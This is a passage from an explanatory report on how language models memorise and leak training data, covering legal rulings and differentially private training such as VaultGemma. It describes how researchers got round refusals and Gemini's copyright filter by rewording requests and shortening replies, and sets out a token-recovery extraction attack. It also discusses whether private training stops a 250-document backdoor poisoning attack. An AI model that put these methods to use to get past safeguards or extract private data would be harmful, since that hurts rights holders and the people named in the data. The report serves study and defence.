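Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading these tables as a ranking of how much each model had memorised, because they chose different settings for each model to get as much text as possible. GPT-4.1 also scored low in large part because it refused to continue, usually at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried refused requests, they recovered more text. Claude's high cost comes mainly from Anthropic's prices for long conversations.

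The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and found 90 days later that the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four systems, and these results do not show how much could be extracted from the newer ones.

These results are also weak evidence of how readily models leak private people's data. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had already memorised heavily. Famous novels appear online in many copies and quotations, whereas someone's home address may appear once. Much of what models repeat most readily isn't private. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined outputs that open models produced from an empty prompt. Of the 100 Olmo 3 outputs that contained long runs of training text, 72 were code-like and eight contained licence or copyright notices. For Comma, another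 open model, half of the 94 such outputs contained a licence or copyright notice.

The ChatGPT experiment is better evidence that models memorise personal details, but it dates from 2023. Its most productive attack returned details of random people. Finding a particular person's phone number would require a targeted attack, and the targeted tests used books and other documents.

### Text that a model has partly memorised

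The invented address shows how a model can memorise nearly all of a passage and still get one word wrong. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure this by counting how many of a passage's n tokens are not the model's top prediction. They call this count k. In the example, k is 1 and n is 4. Fully memorised text has a k of zero.

Chen and Shokri tested ten-token passages from the training data of the open Pythia models. In the version with 6.9 billion weights, 10.5% of the passages had a k of zero, meaning they were fully memorised, and another 19% had a k of one or two. Computer code was the most exposed, with over 40% of passages fully memorised. Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% of all passages as partly memorised, which is too broad, because a model can guess several words in ten of an ordinary sentence it has never seen. A passage with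 a k of five or six may therefore not have been memorised at all.

To recover the missing tokens, they compare the target model with a much smaller one, which has memorised less. A word that the target finds far more likely than the small model does probably comes from the training data. If p is the target's probability for a word and r is the small model's, the score at their chosen setting is:

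score = 2p ÷ (1.5r + 0.5)

In the example, the target gives "High" 0.45 and "Larkspur" 0.40. Suppose the small model gives "High" 0.30, because many streets have that name, and "Larkspur" 0.01. The scores are then 0.95 for "High" and 1.55 for "Larkspur", so the attacker picks the right word.

In practice this rarely worked. On the same Pythia model, the method recovered 9.1% of the passages with one wrong token and 0.2% of those with two. It also introduced mistakes into fully memorised passages, so it recovered only 87.1% of those. By a rough calculation from these averages, it would recover 9.9% of all passages, slightly fewer than the 10.5% an attacker gets by always taking the most likely token. An attacker could run both methods, but would then have to decide which result was correct.

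The attack needs log-probabilities, which commercial providers restrict. Chen and Shokri therefore let the attacker see only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the limit in OpenAI's API. They tested the attack only on open models, using text with no sensitive personal data. Their results suggest that a passage is not necessarily safe just because the model gets one token wrong, but they do not show that commercial models leak personal data this way.

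### Filters, duplicates and unlearning

Providers can check a model's output and block text that matches a protected work. Google does this, and Gemini at first stopped partway through a book with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. Ahmed and colleagues got around this by changing a setting and rewording the request. Keeping Claude's replies shorter was enough to avoid refusals. The researchers often sent hundreds of requests for the next part of a book without being blocked by a filter.

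Personal data is harder to filter than famous books because a provider can keep a list of those books, but no such list exists of everyone's private details. The provider could block anything that looks like a phone number, but users often want the number of a shop or a hospital.

Since repetition increases memorisation, developers can also remove duplicates before training. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* reports that this helped in earlier experiments, but Nasr and colleagues found almost no benefit when they compared Pythia models trained with and without duplicate documents. For the models with 6.9 billion weights, they estimated about 6.76 million extractable passages in both cases. The memorised share of output rose slightly when duplicates were removed, from 0.55% to 0.60%. They attribute these results to the coarse method, which removed duplicate documents but left many passages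 that were repeated across different documents. Even a finer method might not be enough, because *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites evidence that exact repetition is not the only cause of memorisation.

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove particular memorised text, usually through further training or by editing its weights. Chen and Shokri suggest using it to raise k for sensitive passages, but did not test this. The main difficulty is telling whether the text is gone. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced every one during the attack. The related model without chat training completed 75%. A developer who tested ChatGPT only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that the passages were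 gone, although a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning could bring many of them back.

Chat training was not designed to erase text, so this is not a fair test of unlearning methods. It does show that a convincing test has to include attacks, and ideally fine-tuning. Developers can instead limit memorisation during training with differential privacy, which mathematically bounds the influence of each example.

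### Whether the weights contain the data

On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had brought the claim. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court found that copyright law permits neither storing the lyrics in the model's weights nor reproducing them in its answers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court also held that Germany's copyright exception for text and data mining did not apply.

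The court ordered OpenAI to compensate GEMA and to stop both kinds of copying, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), OpenAI must also disclose how much revenue it earned from the lyrics. The judges saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice, but they noted that a Hungarian case already before it, C-250/25, would clarify the questions of interpretation. OpenAI has appealed.

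A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge, Joanna Smith, wrote that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The weights were therefore not an "infringing copy" under English law.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA argued that OpenAI's model had memorised particular lyrics. Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. Getty argued that the weights were still an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have broken the law. The London ruling therefore leaves open what an English court would decide about a model that could write out a whole novel.

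Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that no British court had considered it before, and that Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file. A win for Getty might affect only some models. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability distributes weights in Britain only for the downloadable version, and keeps the web version's weights on servers abroad. Even if Getty won, a company could perhaps avoid liability for importing an infringing copy by offering its model only online, from servers abroad.

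Two US courts ruled in 2025 that training a language model can be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. Both noted that the authors who sued had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Ahmed and colleagues have since produced such evidence, though for different models. Its legal weight may depend on how they got it, since Gemini and Grok reproduced text when asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after repeated attempts to get past their safeguards.

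In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous under European data protection law, and told regulators to judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it carries at most an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

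The 2023 version of ChatGPT seems unlikely to have met that standard, given the data that $200 of queries recovered. If a model isn't anonymous, the people in its training data may have rights over it, including a right to have their data erased. A filter would stop the model from showing an address to users, but the address would still be in the weights.

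## Training a model with a formal limit on what it can memorise

Filters and unlearning deal with text that a model has already memorised, whereas differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any one example during training. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model trained this way from scratch, which anyone can download. It was the largest such open model, and no larger or newer one appears to have come out by December 2026. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model in November 2026. VaultGemma does protect its training data, but the protection is narrow, and the model performs roughly as well as an ordinary one from 2019.

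### What the guarantee promises

Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one example. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of outcomes O:

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

An outcome can be anything about the trained model, such as whether it completes a prompt with a particular person's phone number. The probabilities come from random choices made during training.

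With ε = 2, the multiplier e² is about 7.39. If an outcome would have a 1% chance without the example, it has at most a 7.4% chance with it, ignoring δ. That may sound like weak protection, but most secrets start out far less likely than 1%. A model that has never seen a ten-digit phone number and guesses at random has a one in 10 billion chance of getting it right. For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so if the number was in a single training example, the chance is at most:

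7.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is still less than one in a billion.

The limit applies to the model's weights, so it holds however many questions an attacker asks. It would also hold against the kind of fine-tuning that brought back ChatGPT's hidden passages, as long as the attacker did not already have the secret. No filter or unlearning method described so far offers this guarantee.

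### Capping each example and adding noise

The usual method is called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. The program picks a random batch of examples, giving each one the same chance of inclusion.
2. For each example separately, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change to predict that example better.
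3. It caps the gradient's length at C by shrinking any longer gradient. With two weights and C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It averages the capped gradients and adds random noise to every number.
5. It updates the weights with the result and starts again.

For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the update uses:

g̃ = (1/B) Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise

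With the cap, no example can shift the batch's total by more than C, however unusual it is. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the example was in the batch.

The noise has to be big enough to hide one example whatever the size of the batch, so averaging over a large batch dilutes it. VaultGemma's noise, before averaging, was about 0.614C for each weight. Over a billion weights, that makes a random push of length 0.614 × √10⁹ ≈ 19,400C. Averaging over 1,024 examples would reduce the push to 19C, but the average of the real gradients can never exceed C. A smaller batch could use somewhat less noise, but the push would still be much larger than the average gradient. Google used batches of about 518,000 examples, which reduced the push to 0.04C.

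Training with batches of this size takes a lot of computation. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips, with 1,024 tokens per example. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight, whereas a common rule is to use 20 per weight. Developers often exceed that rule for small models anyway, so the comparison overstates the extra computation that privacy requires, though it is still large.

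A smaller drawback is that computing a separate gradient for every example slows training. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's software for private training, which ran at 62% to 75% of the speed of ordinary training in tests on small transformers, the design behind most language models. The paper also warns that mistakes are hard to notice, because a model with broken privacy protection trains smoothly and scores better. One common shortcut is to shuffle the data and read it in order while calculating ε as though each batch were sampled at random, which invalidates the guarantee. VaultGemma's developers did sample at random, then padded or trimmed each batch to a fixed size.

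### VaultGemma's results

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and science articles as its Gemma 2 models. The formal limit on memorisation applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Long documents span several sequences, and short ones share a sequence.

To test memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches differing by up to 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared had memorised a detectable amount, though newer generations memorised less. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, even though it used the older Gemma 2 recipe. Prompting with ordinary text can miss memorised passages, as it did with ChatGPT, so the formal guarantee is stronger evidence than this test.

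The quality cost is easy to see in the benchmark scores. The guessing column shows roughly what random answers would get.

| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 25% | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25% | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next event) | 25% | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
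| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50% | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| SocialIQA (social common sense) | 33% | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50% | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | about 0% | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In Google's announcement of the model, a post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say it is as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That seems about right, since VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three of the six tests they share and loses on the other three. Oddly, GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score is higher than even Gemma 3's, so that row deserves some caution. Gemma 3 also has a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between them.

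The widest gap is in recalling facts, and a separate experiment found the same weakness. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science articles created after 2020, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2, released before any of those articles existed, scored 39.1%.

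When a private model has failed to learn a rare fact, it tends to write something false rather than leave the fact out. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning makes a model spread its probability over more possible next words, and they think some of that probability goes to wrong answers.

VaultGemma is not ready to run an agent either. According to Google's download page for the model, *vaultgemma 1b*, it accepts only 1,024 tokens of context and has had no post-training. A single long email could fill that context.

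### Facts that appear more than once

Sinha and McKenna write that if a private fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally learn it. This is deliberate, because otherwise the model could not learn that Paris is in France. But the training method does not distinguish public facts from private ones, so the model could also learn a home address that someone has posted on 30 websites.

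The definition shows how quickly the protection weakens. For training sets that differ in two examples, apply the limit twice. Here P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of an outcome with both examples, one of them and neither:

P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ ≤ e^ε(e^ε P₂ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ

For k examples, ε becomes kε, and δ becomes δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). With VaultGemma's figures, this gives:

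| Sequences containing the secret | Multiplier | Added term | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005% |
| 3 | 403 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 | no limit |
| 13 | 200 billion | more than 1 | no limit |

By 13 sequences, the added term alone is more than 1, so the formula no longer rules anything out. A calculation tailored to the training method might guarantee protection for more copies, but that protection would still weaken with each one.

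Google also created copies when it prepared the data, by sampling some documents up to seven times to give good sources more weight. The guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate example, so a person whose details were on one web page could be in the table's row for seven copies. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom, though developers rarely have that information for web text.

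### Whether it could stop 250 poisoned documents

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) showed that limiting each example's influence also defends against data poisoning when the attacker can poison only a few examples. But the gibberish backdoor took 250 documents. Even if each document fitted into one sequence, kε would be 500 and the multiplier about 10²¹⁷, so VaultGemma's guarantee could not rule out the attack.

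The attack may still fail, because the same 2019 paper found that private training seemed to resist poisoning better than the theory predicted. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), one reason is that poisoned examples tend to produce unusually large gradients that point in unusual directions, so the cap and the noise both reduce their effect.

A rough calculation suggests that 250 sequences might still be enough. Google's training run used each sequence about four times, so one sequence could push the weights in a given direction by at most 4C in total. Over 100,000 updates, the noise in that direction builds up to about 0.614C × √100,000 ≈ 194C, which is much larger than one sequence's push. But 250 sequences that all pushed the same way could reach about 1,000C, about five times the noise. This is the best case for the attacker, since real examples would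 not all push in exactly the same direction and the calculation ignores how the software rescales each update.

Experiments on other models don't settle whether differentially private training prevents backdoors. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier work in which DP-SGD gave some protection against particular kinds of poisoning but did poorly against backdoors. *Amulet* (2025) reports that where private training had any effect on a backdoor, a smaller ε suppressed it more. Private training lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points at ε = 1 and up to 2.0 at ε = 8. *Amulet* also warns that results change with the model, the attack and the value of ε, and that private models can sometimes be easier to poison than ordinary ones. Nobody appears to have tried the 250-document attack on a model pretrained with differential privacy.

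Private training is more dependable against an attacker who poisons the data to make other people's secrets leak. *Truth Serum* (2022) points out that differential privacy protects a user's data even when the training set is poisoned. The definition covers every pair of training sets that differ in one example, so the protection holds even if an attacker wrote the rest.

### Private fine-tuning on a company's own records

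A company that wants a model to learn from its customer records can take an existing model and use DP-SGD only for the fine-tuning. This takes much less computation than private pretraining, and the model keeps the abilities it already had. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this method to a tool that suggests code to programmers, so that the tool can adapt to a project's private code. Google has fine-tuned models with several billion weights with differential privacy, according to the *JAX-Privacy* paper. Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, covered how others could do this in the cloud.

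Noor and colleagues measured how well this protects secrets and how much it reduces accuracy. They fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks, plus 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers), each repeated between one and 50 times. They trained each model three times in each of three ways: normally, with the cap but no noise, and with both at ε = 5. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in its answer. The table pools the three runs, so each extraction rate is out of 2,400. The accuracy columns show results on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%.

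| Model | Secrets extracted, normal training | Secrets extracted, cap only | Secrets extracted, cap and noise | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, cap and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 34.6% | 15.2% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 45.7% | 28.8% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 7.3% | 9.1% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 5.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

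The noise clearly matters, since the cap alone helped some models and not others. Private fine-tuning also protected secrets better than the formula guarantees. With 50 copies of a secret, kε is 250, which is too high for the guarantee to be meaningful. The researchers still extracted nothing with ten attempts per secret, though a more determined attacker might succeed.

A company can't rely on private pretraining to protect records it adds later. VaultGemma's row shows that, after normal fine-tuning, the model leaked 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues argue that private fine-tuning alone can also create a false sense of security, because the model retains anything it memorised in pretraining.

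Accuracy fell sharply, and VaultGemma did no better than guessing. But Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 examples to keep the three methods comparable, and private training works worst with small batches. A company that tuned the method properly would probably lose less accuracy. The low accuracy also makes the perfect privacy score less impressive, since a model can't leak much of its training data if it learned little from it.

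In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, the losses were smaller but affected the model's ability to learn new information, which is a main reason a company would fine-tune. They trained GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that did not exist when it was pretrained. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims about these products were correct. Normal fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, and private fine-tuning raised it to 33.8% at ε = 16. At ε = 8 it was 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about them. Its knowledge from pretraining was largely unharmed.

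Private fine-tuning therefore suits patterns that appear in thousands of records, such as how a company words its replies, and not the price in one supplier's email. The office assistant would still have to search the mailbox for the price, and that would put the email in its context, where the training guarantee doesn't apply. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate way to protect text in the context. It blends the model's predictions with and without the sensitive words to limit their effect on the answer. This method would be awkward for an assistant that has to report the supplier's price accurately.

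### What it would cost at the frontier

Nobody has published a privately pretrained model close in size to the leading commercial ones. The best guide is *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), for which McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at many noise levels. They found that the best model size is much smaller for private training than for ordinary training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, it is about 100 million weights instead of about 10 billion.

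More computing power also eventually stops helping, which has not been true of ordinary models. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, their projections show almost no improvement beyond about 10²⁰ operations. To improve the model further, a developer has to accept a larger ε or find more data. They estimate that training a billion-weight model well could take data from a billion people, even at ε = 10.

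VaultGemma avoided this problem by protecting sequences instead of people, since its dataset has about 13 billion sequences. A developer that wanted to protect each person when training a much larger model might not have data from enough people. Sinha and McKenna believe better methods can narrow the quality gap. Their formulas predicted VaultGemma's final training error to within 1%, but they are based on small models, so applying them to a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be a long extrapolation.
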